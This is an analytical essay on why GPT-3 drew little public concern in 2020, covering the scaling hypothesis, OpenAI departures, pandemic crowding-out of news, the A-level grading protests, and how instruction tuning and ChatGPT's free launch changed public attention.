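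Gwern argued in *The Scaling Hypothesis* that small reductions in the penalty hide large gains in ability because a model learns the easy patterns first, so a fall from 1.73 to 1.24 can matter even though it does not sound frightening. Early in training, a model picks up which letters are common, then which words exist, then which words occur together. The remaining mistakes are rare and subtle. If a model calls Janelle "he" instead of "she", the one-letter error hardly affects the average penalty, but a person notices it at once. Predicting the last word of a detective story or the result of a calculation may need something like reasoning. If so, a model can only keep reducing its penalty by getting better at reasoning. Few-shot prompting looked like an example of an ability gained this way, since nobody had designed GPT-3 to learn tasks from its prompt.

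Gwern put the cost of training GPT-3 at perhaps $5 million and thought models with trillions of parameters might need $10 million to $100 million, which is little by the standards of large scientific or military projects. GPT-3 was also crude by 2020 standards, with an old design and training only on text. Gwern found it "scary" that such a basic design had worked so well and left so much room for improvement.

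The weak point is the step from a lower penalty to particular abilities. Gwern admitted not knowing what a model with a penalty of 1.24 could do, and knew of nobody else who did. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024) turned this into a formal objection in *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?* They argued that the claim that errors fall along a curve can be tested, but the claim that new abilities will emerge cannot, because it does not specify which abilities or when. That is a fair criticism of the hypothesis as science, but it is less helpful to someone deciding whether to worry, because not knowing when a dangerous ability will appear is little reassurance.

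In an appendix that also discusses later models, Gwern explained why capable systems could be dangerous. He argued that a model trained on human writing learns to imitate people who pursue goals, including bad ones, and can therefore act like them when prompted and connected to other software. GPT-3 was too unreliable to do much harm this way, so in 2020 this part of the argument depended on systems that nobody had built.

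A sensible person could have rejected the whole argument in 2020, and most AI laboratories seem to have done so. By late October, five months after the GPT-3 paper, Gwern could find no comparable model from any competitor. Gwern had asked in the essay whether GPT-3 would start an arms race towards much larger systems trained on text, video and thousands of tasks, and added the answer "Roughly, yes" in October 2025.

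Some people inside established institutions had the same thought at the time. Deep Ganguli was then research director of Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI. Field (2025), in *It's their job to keep AI from destroying everything*, an article for The Verge, describes him reading the GPT-3 paper one night in May 2020, during lockdown, and worrying. He saw no sign in the data that progress was slowing and tried to picture the next five years. Hindsight may have sharpened this recollection, which was published more than five years later, after Ganguli had moved to Anthropic and started its team studying AI's effects on society. But he did take up the subject within a year, when he helped write the report of an expert workshop on GPT-3 held in October 2020.

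### The departures from OpenAI

Dario Amodei, OpenAI's vice-president of research, helped build GPT-2 and GPT-3. He resigned in December 2020 and founded Anthropic the following year with several colleagues, including his sister Daniela. If senior people had left in public protest over safety, their departure could have given the public a warning it did not get in 2020.

OpenAI's announcement of 29 December contained nothing of the kind, and a reader would have taken it for an ordinary change of jobs. OpenAI (2020) wrote that Amodei and "a handful of OpenAI colleagues" were planning a project that would probably focus less on products and more on research. Altman wished them well. Amodei told his co-workers that he was proud of their work and that they all shared the goal of safe artificial general intelligence (AI with the full range of human abilities).

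Later accounts describe a bitter split, though they stress different causes. The journalist Karen Hao, in *Gods and Demons*, a chapter of her 2025 book *Empire of AI*, emphasises the danger of AI. She writes that Anthropic's founders fundamentally disagreed with Altman and other executives about how seriously to take the possibility that AI would devastate civilisation. Amodei was also alarmed by Altman's conduct, including a lack of openness about the Microsoft deal.

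Altman's biographer, Keach Hagey, also found plenty of evidence for the safety explanation, but her later report puts more emphasis on personal conflict, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic reportedly views itself as the antidote to OpenAI's "tobacco industry" approach*. In that account, much of the conflict was between Amodei and OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman. Amodei tried to limit Brockman's influence over the language models, and he repeatedly felt overlooked, for instance when he was left out of a meeting with Barack Obama. The two had also clashed over whether OpenAI might one day sell artificial general intelligence to governments, an idea Amodei found unacceptable.

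The two accounts could both be true, since someone can fear a technology and also resent the colleagues building it. Both rely on the memories of people whose companies had since become rivals, and each side had reasons to flatter itself. The true mix of motives made no difference to the public in 2020, because nobody involved was discussing the dispute publicly.

### Why the alarm stayed within a small circle

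Disagreement among experts is the easiest explanation to document. A newspaper reader looking for guidance could have learned that GPT-3 was a powerful tool for propagandists, a program that repeated patterns of language without understanding them, or an early step towards superhuman machines. Professors and research centres supported the first two views, while the best-known statement of the third was on the personal website of Gwern, a pseudonymous writer. Gwern thought the experts' calm was part of the problem, and accused AI researchers of caring more about "placating public concern" than about making forecasts they could be held to. But disagreement can't be the whole explanation, because experts were still divided in 2023, when prominent researchers signed open letters about the dangers of AI and the subject reached the front pages.

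No comparable letter about GPT-3 seems to have circulated in 2020, and no famous person campaigned about the model. A minor appeal may have escaped notice, but a major one would have left traces. Stephen Hawking, an obvious candidate to lead one, had died in 2018. Elon Musk, who had often warned about AI, complained publicly about OpenAI's licence to Microsoft instead. Amodei left OpenAI on polite terms. The October workshop brought together specialists from computer science, philosophy, political science and other fields, and *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (Tamkin, Brundage and colleagues, 2021) described it four months later. The participants met under Chatham House rules, which let people report what was said but not who said it. These rules help experts speak frankly, but they also meant that journalists could not quote a worried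 participant by name.

People who took the scaling argument seriously mostly responded by changing jobs or giving money. Hao writes that the leap from GPT-2 to GPT-3 strengthened the belief that preventing an AI catastrophe was urgent, especially within effective altruism, a movement that seeks the most useful ways of doing good. By estimates she cites, funding for AI safety research connected with the movement passed $100 million in both 2021 and 2022, after averaging less than half that over the previous seven years. The movement's online forums encouraged members to work at the leading laboratories and influence them from within. It is conjecture, but consistent with what alarmed people are known to have done, that those who had just joined OpenAI to make it safer were badly placed to campaign against it.

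The way OpenAI presented GPT-3 probably mattered too. In 2019 the company announced GPT-2 with a warning about misuse and was mocked for it. In May 2020, according to Gwern, it released the GPT-3 paper with no blog post and no media campaign. From June it had a product to sell. In the December announcement it called the API "our first commercial product", while Mira Murati, the executive who had led the API's launch, described the company's models as "still nascent". The change of tone is well documented, but it is harder to say whether it kept the public calm, because the paper discussed misuse at length, anyone could read it, and The Telegraph ran an alarming headline without prompting from OpenAI.

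Specialists may also have had a reason to avoid warning the public. Brown and colleagues noticed that talk of misuse on the forums they watched rose and fell with media coverage of language models, so a prominent warning could have given ideas to people inclined to misuse them. There is no direct evidence that anyone stayed quiet for this reason in 2020.

When fears about GPT-3 did reach the press, readers could treat the model as one more example of a problem they had been hearing about for years. Axios' *The disinformation threat from text-generating AI* (2021) called the combination of GPT-3 and experienced human operators "nothing less than frightening", and compared the threat with the Russian campaign around the 2016 American election. Nautilus' *Welcome to the Next Level of Bullshit* (2020) presented the model as the next stage of a "post-truth world". The affair at Google became part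 of an existing argument about racism and the power of technology companies.

This probably made the model itself less alarming, although no survey tested it. The recommended remedies were familiar too. CSET advised defenders against automated propaganda to go after the fake accounts that spread it, since GPT-3's writing was too hard to tell from a person's. Anyone who followed that advice would have kept worrying about fake accounts, much as they had before GPT-3.

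## Whether the pandemic crowded GPT-3 out

The pandemic may partly explain why GPT-3 drew little mass concern. Anyone trying to warn the public about the model in the summer of 2020 would have had to compete for attention with a virus that was killing thousands of people a day. But this explanation combines claims about newsrooms, readers and emotions, and some of them are much better supported than others.

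### Space, attention and worry

Editors moved space and reporters to the pandemic, which could have crowded out GPT-3. AI coverage may have been unusually vulnerable because a few journalists wrote so much of it. *The news framing of artificial intelligence* (Nguyen and Hekman, 2022) counted 1,098 people writing about AI in four outlets but found that a handful of them dominated. Cade Metz alone wrote close to 200 articles for Wired and The New York Times. Moving two or three such people to vaccines or contact-tracing apps could have noticeably cut a publication's AI coverage. The best-known of them still covered GPT-3, though. Metz wrote The New York Times' long article on it that November, and Tom Simonite, another prolific author, covered it for Wired.

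The pandemic could also have crowded GPT-3 out among readers, since someone with twenty minutes for the news may spend all of them on case numbers and school closures. The main idea of agenda-setting research is that the more coverage an issue gets, the more important people think it is, whatever their opinion about it. Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw proposed this in 1972, after finding that undecided voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, ranked the issues of the 1968 election much as the news had. Later researchers added a zero-sum version, in which one issue can gain the public's attention only if others lose it.

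The remaining possibility is that people read about GPT-3 but had no worry to spare for it. According to what psychologists call the finite pool of worry hypothesis, people have a limited capacity for worry, so a new threat makes them worry less about old ones, even those they still hear about. Elke Weber applied the hypothesis to the environment in the 1990s, and there was some evidence that the 2008 recession had made people worry less about climate change.

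### Disasters that happened at the wrong time

In May 1999 a storm in India reportedly killed 278 people. On the same day, a month after the Columbine massacre, a 15-year-old shot six classmates at a high school near Atlanta. American television networks covered the shooting extensively and didn't cover the storm. They had covered a storm of similar size in India about a year earlier, when there was less other news. Two days after that earlier storm, the US ambassador declared it a disaster, which released American aid. The victims of the 1999 storm got no aid from the US government.

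Eisensee and Strömberg (2007), in *News Droughts, News Floods, and U.S. Disaster Relief*, showed that this was part of a pattern. Worse disasters get both more coverage and more aid, so to isolate the effect of coverage they needed events that fill the news but are unrelated to a disaster's severity, such as the Olympic Games. They also measured "news pressure", the number of minutes evening news programmes gave to their top three items, averaged over the 40 days after a disaster. On the day of O. J. Simpson's acquittal in 1995, the top three items took up 16 and a half minutes of a half-hour programme, and NBC reported nothing else.

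Eisensee and Strömberg examined 5,212 natural disasters between 1968 and 2002, of which about 10% had made the evening news. When the top three news items ran 2.4 minutes longer than usual, a disaster's chance of coverage fell by about 4 percentage points and its chance of American relief by about 3. During the Olympics, the chance of coverage fell by 5 points and the chance of relief by 6. Both drops in coverage are large relative to the 10% baseline.

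So crowding out is real, and it can change what governments do. But the disasters that lost their place were marginal stories that editors would have covered on a quieter day. GPT-3 was probably a marginal story too. Nobody had died, there was little to film, and experts disagreed about whether it mattered. That made it easy to displace, but editors would have had just as weak a reason to cover it in 2019.

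The comparison with television is imperfect because an evening programme of fixed length has to drop one item to add another, while a news website can publish an article about GPT-3 without removing one about hospitals. Online, front-page space is scarce. Television news can also run longer for very large events. Eisensee and Strömberg left 11 September 2001 out of their measure because the networks had abandoned the half-hour format that day.

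### How full was the news?

*Quantifying Online News Media Coverage of the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Krawczyk, Chelkowski and colleagues, 2021) provides the best measure of the pandemic's share of the news. It covers headlines and summaries from the front pages of 172 news websites in 11 countries. Between January and mid-October 2020, roughly a quarter of the articles (about 1.14 million of 4.48 million) contained a word such as "coronavirus", "lockdown" or "pandemic". The share was highest from March to May but stayed above 20% afterwards, including when the GPT-3 demonstrations spread in July and when The Guardian published its essay in September.

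This count could be too low or too high, depending on what one wants to measure. It leaves out a report on crowded hospitals that uses none of the chosen words, but includes an article about a football season interrupted by lockdown, which a football fan would have read as football news.

Other major news also competed with the virus for coverage. A police officer murdered George Floyd in Minneapolis on 25 May, three days before the GPT-3 paper came out. By the time OpenAI opened its API on 11 June, protests had spread across the United States and to many other countries. The New York Times estimated from polls in early July that between 15 million and 26 million Americans had taken part. The presidential election followed. On American sites, Krawczyk and colleagues found the virus in 25.9% of front-page articles, Donald Trump in 15.3% and both in 3.8%, so about 37% mentioned at least one.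 Ten days after the Guardian essay appeared, the Supreme Court justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg died, and two weeks later Trump announced that he had caught the virus.

Even without the pandemic, editors would have had enough news to cover in 2020, including the election and, most likely, some version of the protests. The protests also show that a story with a death on video and huge crowds in the street could displace coverage of the virus, at least for a while.

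Editors also put lighter news on the front page. The English-language sites in the study ran 63,155 front-page articles on sport and 2,746 mentioning cats or kittens, compared with 7,195 on climate change. They had room for a few more stories about GPT-3 if editors had thought enough people wanted to read them.

### How much coverage could GPT-3 have lost?

Suppose the pandemic took up 25% of the space in the news and cut coverage of every other subject by 25%. Without the pandemic, a newspaper that ran three articles about GPT-3 in 2020 would have run four, and one more article would hardly have made an indifferent public worried.

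But subjects almost certainly did not lose space in equal proportions. Editors still had technology sections to fill, which protected GPT-3 to some extent. Subjects connected with the virus gained space. Sisco, Constantino and colleagues analysed 82,000 news articles for a conference poster, *A Finite Pool of Worry or a Finite Pool of Attention?* (2020), and found that when coverage of COVID-19 rose, coverage of climate change and terrorism fell, while coverage of the economy and unemployment rose. If some subjects gained, others must have lost more than their share, and GPT-3 may have been among them because it had no obvious connection with the virus.

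Climate change gives an idea of how much attention other subjects could lose during the pandemic. Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19 on UK climate change perceptions*, searched about 124 million tweets from the United Kingdom. The share containing the word "climate" fell by 56%, from 0.145% in the year before March 2020 to 0.064% in the months after. Spisak, State and colleagues (2022), in *Large-scale decrease in the social salience of climate change*, found a larger drop on Facebook in the United States. Links about climate change fell by 80%, from 0.25% of all links shared on a typical day before late March 2020 to 0.05% between then and early August. That period includes the weeks in which OpenAI published the GPT-3 paper and opened the API, and demonstrations of the model went viral. The number of climate links also fell, so their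 smaller share was not just the result of more posts about the virus.

These losses give a rough upper limit on the attention GPT-3 would have had without the pandemic. A subject that lost a fraction *f* of its attention would otherwise have had 1/(1 − *f*) times as much. The table applies this factor to the average of about 230 tweets a day that named GPT-3 between June 2020 and March 2023, a figure from the Twitter study by Miyazaki and colleagues.

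| Assumed loss of attention | Share lost | Attention without the loss | Tweets a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every subject shrinks equally to make room for the virus | 25% | 1.3 times as much | 310 |
| As large as for climate change on British Twitter | 56% | 2.3 times as much | 520 |
| As large as for climate change on American Facebook | 80% | 5 times as much | 1,150 |
| Large enough to explain the gap with ChatGPT | 98.5% | 65 times as much | 15,000 |

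Even assuming the 80% loss, GPT-3 had less than a tenth of the attention ChatGPT later got on Twitter. The estimate also favors the pandemic explanation, because it assumes the loss lasted until March 2023, while the Facebook figure covers less than five months.

This arithmetic could understate the pandemic's effect, because attention often attracts more attention. A front-page article can lead to a radio discussion, a politician's remark and ten more articles. If GPT-3 was just short of that point in July 2020, losing a quarter of its coverage could have kept it from getting there. Nobody can rule this out. Still, GPT-3 had several chances to attract wider attention. Hundreds of outlets discussed it during the summer, and in September the Guardian essay became one of the most-read articles on the newspaper's website, but interest faded within days each time.

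Attention to climate change did return that autumn, while the virus was still spreading. Spisak and colleagues found that Americans shared many more links about it during the record wildfires, especially in the West, closest to the fires. The pandemic could draw attention away from a subject for months, but people returned to it when they had something in front of them to react to.

### AI coverage peaked before the virus appeared

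Two groups of researchers have counted articles about AI over the relevant years. Both found that coverage dropped, as the pandemic explanation predicts, but they disagree about when the drop began.

Nguyen and Hekman collected 3,098 articles published between January 2010 and May 2021 in The New York Times, The Guardian, Wired and Gizmodo. They included articles that used "AI" or "artificial intelligence" at least twice in the text or once in the title or short description. Coverage peaked in 2018 and then declined. In *Disappointment or hype?*, Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026) counted articles from 2010 to 2024 in The New York Times, The Washington Post and The Wall Street Journal that the ProQuest news database listed with AI as a main subject. They found that coverage peaked in 2019, declined with some fluctuations through 2022, and rose sharply in 2023.

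The two samples overlap only in The New York Times, which supplied 15% of Nguyen and Hekman's articles. Wired and Gizmodo supplied 45%, and technology publications may drop a subject sooner than general and business newspapers do. The counting rules probably matter as well. A keyword search is less strict than a database subject heading and picks up a review of a television series about robots. The largest of Nguyen and Hekman's 14 groups of articles was "Robots in Culture", which had 691 articles and typical words including "show", "fiction" and "novel". Neither study tested what caused the difference, so these are only likely reasons.

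If AI coverage peaked in 2018, it was already falling in 2019, before anyone had heard of COVID-19, and the pandemic can at most have deepened a decline that had other causes. A 2019 peak fits crowding out better, because the fall then begins in 2020. But a yearly count can't separate January and February 2020 from the spring, and the fashion for AI stories, which had lasted since about 2016, may have been ending anyway. Articles also got longer, from an average of about 1,000 words in 2010 to about 1,400 in 2020 in Nguyen and Hekman's sample, so the number of articles somewhat understates how much AI coverage there was by 2020.

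A chart in *Voices and media frames in the public debate on artificial intelligence* (Zai, Rohrbach and Hänggli Fricker, 2025) appears to contradict both studies. It shows the number of articles mentioning "artificial intelligence" in Factiva, another news database, and the paper describes the rise since the early 2010s as continuous. The search covered every publication and language in the database and required only one mention, so a stock market report that called a company an "artificial intelligence" firm would count. When Zai and colleagues had people read 2,594 articles from eight newspapers, they excluded about 1,000, mostly because the articles mentioned AI without discussing it. The term could easily have kept spreading through business news while editors commissioned fewer articles about AI itself.

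According to Vicsek and colleagues, AI coverage had still not recovered by the middle of 2022, even as the pandemic receded. This counts somewhat against the pandemic explanation, but the virus receded slowly and other news replaced it. The Omicron variant caused record infections in the winter of 2021–22, and Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. A proponent of the crowding-out explanation could therefore argue that there was no quiet year in which AI coverage could have recovered.

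GPT-2 was released in 2019, during a fairly quiet news period when AI coverage was at or near its peak. It was weaker than GPT-3, but even so, limited competing news and a warning from OpenAI were evidently not enough to frighten the public.

### What newspapers printed about AI when they had the space

Crowding out would explain a shortage of articles about AI, but it would not explain why the articles that did appear were so calm.

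Vicsek and colleagues examined newspaper coverage of AI from July 2021 to June 2022, a year that ended five months before ChatGPT's release. They kept articles that discussed AI in the title or first paragraph, and three graduate students coded each one on 40 questions, such as which risks and benefits it mentioned. The sample had 208 articles, with 100 from The Wall Street Journal, 60 from The New York Times and 48 from The Washington Post. That is about four a week across the three newspapers, a modest number but enough to raise an alarm if journalists had wanted to.

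Of the 208 articles, some 53% mentioned things AI could not do, far more than mentioned any other drawback. About a quarter discussed bias or inequality, and about a tenth discussed fake news and deepfakes. Only five mentioned large-scale job losses, and only a few mentioned a possible threat to human existence. The terms "superintelligence" and "artificial general intelligence" hardly appeared, usually in complaints about exaggeration.

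Most articles used the language of neither hype nor disappointment, but disappointment was more common than hype. The New York Times described IBM's Watson, once a celebrated quiz champion, as an example of "technological hype and hubris". A Wall Street Journal headline warned that the hype about AI "doesn't always match reality". A year earlier, GPT-3 was already generating billions of words a day. The Washington Post came closest to alarm. One of its writers suggested that "we might finally have spawned something we cannot govern", but such passages were rare even there.

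These are elite American newspapers, and popular ones might have been more sensational. Zai and colleagues included four tabloids, among them The Sun and the New York Post, in a study of the two years up to mid-November 2022, and found much the same mood. The newspapers most often presented AI as progress, in 35.5% of cases by their manual count, and mostly as welcome progress. Neither study covers the summer of 2020, when GPT-3 was new and the tone may have been different.

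If journalists had been eager to warn people about language models but lacked room, the warnings should have appeared in the space they did have. Their coverage suggests that most of them did not think there was much to warn about, at least not yet.

### Did fear of the virus use up other fears?

Under the finite pool of worry hypothesis, the pandemic could have reduced concern even among people who had read all about GPT-3. Nobody seems to have tested the hypothesis on concern about AI in 2020, but several groups tested it on climate change, which many people were worried about before the pandemic.

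Evensen and colleagues surveyed 2,777 British residents in April 2019 and 1,858 of them again in the second half of June 2020, after three months of lockdown and just after OpenAI had opened its API. Their answers to three of four questions about the seriousness of climate change did not change significantly. Answers to the fourth, about the danger to "you and your family", fell by only a tenth of a point on a five-point scale. When asked which was the bigger threat to the future of the world, 55% chose climate change and 33% chose COVID-19. The two were nearly even when the question was about the United Kingdom alone.

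This is strong evidence against a simple finite pool of worry, given how frightening the virus was, but it is not conclusive. The Australian bushfires and large climate protests also took place in the 14 months between the surveys, and may have raised concern about the climate while the virus lowered it. Evensen and colleagues thought this was unlikely to fully explain the result, and suggested that climate change had become a "permanent member" of many people's pool of worry.

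*Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry* (Sisco, Constantino and colleagues, 2023) used surveys, tweets and news articles to study the same question in the United States, Italy and China. It found that as the virus took up more of people's attention and worry, they paid less attention to climate change but did not worry about it less, which fits the British results well. The 2020 poster went further and concluded that "worry begets worry", since people who became more worried about the virus also became more worried about the climate.

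That slogan is probably too strong. In the preprint's tables, worry about climate change rose only slightly with the number of COVID-19 cases. If the tables use natural logarithms, an increase from one case a day to 10,000 would have added about a tenth of a point to the average answer. Worry about terrorism did not change measurably. An American survey of 5,059 people found a much closer link between worry about the virus and worry about the climate, but it compared different people at one time, and anxious people tend to worry about many things.

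Evidence from Twitter points the other way. *COVID-19, climate change, and the finite pool of worry* reports that people tweeted less about climate change on days with more COVID-19 cases and deaths. That alone could reflect less attention rather than less worry. But *Finite pool of worry and emotions in climate change tweets during COVID-19* (2025) finds that the wording of nearly 24 million tweets about climate change expressed less fear and anxiety when the virus surged, even after allowing for media coverage, hurricanes and the presidential election. The effect was strongest in 2020 and weakened over the next two years. However, people who post about climate change are not typical. The most anxious of them may also have switched to posting about the virus, which would make the remaining tweets calmer even if no one worried less. Repeated interviews with the same people are better evidence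 of how ordinary people felt than the wording of tweets is.

Attention therefore seems to be limited, but it is doubtful that worry is. GPT-3 differs from climate change, however, because people had been hearing about the climate for decades, and a worry that old can persist through a few months of inattention. Worry about language models had to start from almost nothing in 2020, and people can't begin to worry about something they haven't noticed. A shortage of attention might therefore prevent a new fear from forming even if it does little to weaken an established one. This is the best version of the pandemic explanation, and the climate studies do not refute it.

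### An algorithm on the front page

In August 2020, between the GPT-3 demonstrations and the Guardian essay, British teenagers protested against an algorithm used to set their grades. The government had cancelled school exams because of the virus. For A-levels, the exams that decide university places, the English regulator Ofqual asked teachers to predict each pupil's grade and rank the pupils in each subject. A statistical model then assigned grades, relying heavily on how the school's earlier pupils had done. When the results came out on 13 August, almost 40% of grades were lower than teachers had predicted. Strong pupils at schools with weak records were especially likely to be marked down, while small classes, which were more common at private schools, got grades closer to their teachers' predictions.

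Pupils gathered outside the Department for Education and chanted obscenities about the algorithm. On 17 August, four days after the results, the government gave in and let pupils have the grades their teachers had given them if those were higher. Boris Johnson, the prime minister, later blamed a "mutant algorithm".

This was an AI story only in a loose sense, because Ofqual's model was a fairly simple formula that learned nothing and was much less sophisticated than GPT-3. But it shows that the British public could become very angry about a computer system making decisions about people, even in the middle of the pandemic. The story led the news for days, when the virus had already killed more than 40,000 people in the country.

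Coverage of the exam results doesn't prove that the pandemic had no effect on other news, since the pandemic had caused the problem. The exam results got more attention because they were connected with the virus, as did news about unemployment. A big story can help similar stories get covered. Eisensee and Strömberg found that a disaster was about 7 percentage points more likely to make the news if the networks had covered one of the same type on another continent in the previous three days, although they had expected that the media might get bored.

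The other difference was that the grading algorithm affected people personally. In August 2020, hundreds of thousands of families received individual grades, and many lost a university place they had been counting on. They didn't need news coverage to know that an algorithm could affect their lives. GPT-3 had no comparable direct effect on families at the time.

### A book about extinction, published in March 2020

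The pandemic may even have helped people who wanted to talk about the end of the world. In March 2020, as countries were going into lockdown, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord published *The Precipice*, a book about existential risks of all kinds. He put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at about one in six. He attributed most of that risk to AI that does not share human goals, which he put at one in ten. He estimated the risk from engineered pandemics at one in thirty and from natural ones at one in ten thousand.

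The pandemic made Ord's subject very topical. Everyone could see that governments could fail to prepare for a disaster even after experts had warned of it for years, which is close to Ord's argument. The pandemic also gave newspapers and broadcasters a reason to interview a philosopher about catastrophes, and anyone who read his book learned that he considered AI a much greater danger than any disease.

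*The Precipice* was widely reviewed and became one of the best-known books on human extinction, which suggests that the pandemic did not simply drive other dangers out of people's minds. But one book can't prove much, and its readers were unusual in choosing to spend several hours thinking about extinction. The virus also made Ord's chapter on pandemics easier to relate to than his pages on AI, which needed more explaining. Ord had finished writing before GPT-3 came out, so he could not explain how it was relevant to his argument. People who already feared AI made that connection for themselves in the summer of 2020, but few others did.

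### What evidence would settle it

A proper test would apply Eisensee and Strömberg's method to many AI announcements. Researchers would list the releases of the past decade and have specialists rate their importance without looking at the press coverage. They would then check whether equally important releases got less coverage when elections, wars, sporting events or outbreaks were filling the news. Researchers can't separate the effect of the virus from everything else about the model and the year by studying GPT-3 alone.

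Suppose that, as with the disasters, 10% of announcements make the news in ordinary weeks and 6% in crowded ones. The test would then need about 700 announcements from each kind of week to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance. There are probably enough product launches and research papers for that, but very few that resemble GPT-3.

Comparing countries the virus hit hard with those it largely spared is a poor test of crowding out, because the pandemic took up much of the news in both. New Zealand went 102 days without a known case of local transmission, up to 11 August 2020, a period that includes the GPT-3 paper, the API and the July demonstrations. If New Zealanders had been more alarmed by GPT-3 than Americans were, that would be good evidence for crowding out. But Krawczyk and colleagues found that the pandemic took up between 20%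 and 30% of front-page news in every country they studied, including New Zealand.

Coverage would be only half of the test. To measure concern, researchers would have had to ask the same people before and after GPT-3's release whether they had heard of it and how much they worried about AI and about the virus. If the pandemic kept GPT-3 from causing concern, people who paid little attention to the virus should have become more worried about AI once they had heard of GPT-3. Evensen and colleagues had a suitable panel in June 2020, but they asked about the climate rather than AI.

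## What ChatGPT changed

OpenAI released ChatGPT to everyone on 30 November 2022, and by the summer of 2023 concern about language models had risen. This is consistent with concern having been low because the public had nothing to try, but several other changes could also explain the rise. Unlike the GPT-3 of 2020, ChatGPT was trained to follow instructions and hold a conversation. It was free to use on a simple chat page, and users could show each other the results in a screenshot. A few months later, famous scientists also began warning about human extinction.

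### Training a model to answer

Much of the improvement came from instruction tuning, which OpenAI first applied to a family of GPT-3 models called InstructGPT. In the first of three steps described by Ouyang and colleagues, 40 contractors wrote good responses to about 13,000 prompts, some from API users and some of their own, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate those responses.

The contractors then ranked several of the model's responses to each of about 33,000 prompts. The researchers used the rankings to train a second program, called a reward model, to score responses as the contractors would. The gap between two scores is the logarithm of the odds that a person would prefer the higher-scoring response, so a gap of 2 means odds of about 7 to 1, or an 88% chance. In the last step, the language model responded to about 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored the responses, and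 an algorithm adjusted the language model's parameters to make high-scoring responses more likely. Researchers call the method reinforcement learning from human feedback.

Contractors preferred the full-sized InstructGPT's responses to GPT-3's 85% of the time. They even preferred a version with 1.3 billion parameters to GPT-3, which had more than a hundred times as many. When the researchers gave GPT-3 a few-shot prompt to help it follow instructions, contractors still preferred the full-sized InstructGPT, but only 71% of the time. People who had never learned to write such prompts gained the most from the new training.

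In January 2022, OpenAI said the method used to train InstructGPT "unlocks" abilities GPT-3 already had, since it used less than 2% of the computing and data of the original training. Jan Leike illustrated the difference the method made with a request to explain the Moon landing to a six-year-old. Axios reported that InstructGPT skipped the physics and replied that people went to the Moon, took pictures and sent them back to Earth.

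For ChatGPT, OpenAI added training on dialogue. According to OpenAI (2022), trainers wrote conversations, playing both the user and the assistant, with suggestions from a model. The company mixed these with the InstructGPT examples, which it had converted into dialogue, and then repeated the ranking and scoring steps on responses from trainers' chats with the model. OpenAI started from a GPT-3.5 model, an updated GPT-3 that had finished training in early 2022.

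OpenAI's announcement compared ChatGPT with InstructGPT on a request to describe Christopher Columbus's arrival in the US in 2015. InstructGPT wrote that Columbus was very excited to be there. ChatGPT answered that he had died in 1506, then offered to pretend that he had come in 2015. When Kevin Lacker tested GPT-3 in 2020, it had almost never objected to a nonsensical question. ChatGPT's answer was still flawed, because it suggested that Columbus would be shocked to learn that people already lived there, although he had met some of them in 1492.

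### Similar models had been on sale for most of a year

*The inside story of how ChatGPT was built* (Heaven, 2023), published in MIT Technology Review, draws on interviews with four people who had worked on the chatbot. Leike said that ChatGPT was "not a fundamentally more capable model" than what OpenAI had before, and that the same basic models had been on the API for almost a year. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, said that the models' raw abilities didn't differ much on standard tests, but that ChatGPT was "more accessible and usable". It was better at guessing what a user wanted, and users could correct it by replying. Mira Murati also told the investment firm a16z that the API and ChatGPT were "fundamentally the same technology".

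This is the best evidence that access and ease of use mattered more than any sudden advance in ability. It comes from the people who knew the models best, and they had little commercial reason to play down their own success. However, they did have another reason to describe the technology as old, since that made it easier to defend OpenAI's decision to release ChatGPT without treating it as a completely new risk. Liam Fedus, another of the four, also told Heaven that the conversational training "had a big positive impact". Standard tests of the time mostly missed this because they scored models on set questions, not on whether they were pleasant to talk to.

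Sam Altman later said he had expected someone outside OpenAI to build a chat product on its models, and that the company had kept encouraging developers to do it. Until shortly before ChatGPT's release, though, OpenAI's rules made that almost impossible.

### A launch nobody expected much from

*ChatGPT Is Kicking Off an A.I. Arms Race!* (Picciano, 2023) reprints Kevin Roose's New York Times column on how ChatGPT was launched. In mid-November, an executive told staff to release a chatbot within two weeks. The stronger GPT-4 was nearly ready, but some executives feared that rivals would release their chatbots first, so OpenAI updated an unreleased chatbot that used the older technology. Willison (2025) quotes a Forbes report that the company had decided to shelve the chatbot that autumn but reversed the decision, partly because image generators were attracting so much interest.

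Some OpenAI employees thought the public would find a chatbot built on a two-year-old model boring. Willison (2023) quotes an account of a staff betting pool in which the highest guess for ChatGPT's first-week users was 100,000.

ChatGPT was free, whereas developers using GPT-3 had never been able to afford to offer free products for long. Altman put the cost of an average conversation at "single-digit cents", and Roose estimated that OpenAI was spending millions of dollars a week. With Microsoft's backing, OpenAI could wait two months before offering a paid subscription.

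TIME attributed ChatGPT's spread to a page as simple to use as Google's and to the novelty of early requests. One user asked for instructions, in the style of the King James Bible, for removing a peanut butter sandwich from a VCR. Schulman told Heaven that screenshots filled his Twitter feed in the days after the launch.

People shared ChatGPT's answers through screenshots, as they had with GPT-3. OpenAI did not add links for sharing whole conversations until May 2023, according to a timeline Gergely published in *Inside OpenAI*. In July 2020, few people could check a GPT-3 screenshot, because the prompt was often missing and few had access to the model. In December 2022, a screenshot usually included the request, and a sceptical viewer could type the same words into ChatGPT and see what came back. ChatGPT still gave different answers to slightly different wordings, which OpenAI listed among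 its limitations, but nobody needed to learn a special way of writing to get an answer.

### Did 100 million people use it in two months?

ChatGPT had a million users within five days, according to Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Brockman tweeted in December that it had reached two million, but Altman, who thought it unwise to advertise such rapid growth, asked him to delete the tweet.

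The most famous figure is the bank UBS's much larger estimate of 100 million monthly active users in January 2023, which Hu (2023) reported for Reuters in *ChatGPT sets record for fastest-growing user base*. UBS relied on data from Similarweb, which estimates website traffic. At about the same time, two people with knowledge of OpenAI's figures told Roose that ChatGPT had more than 30 million users and roughly five million visits a day. Willison, in *How ChatGPT Kicked Off an A.I. Arms Race*, considered the 30 million figure much more reliable because Similarweb gets some of its data from browser extensions.

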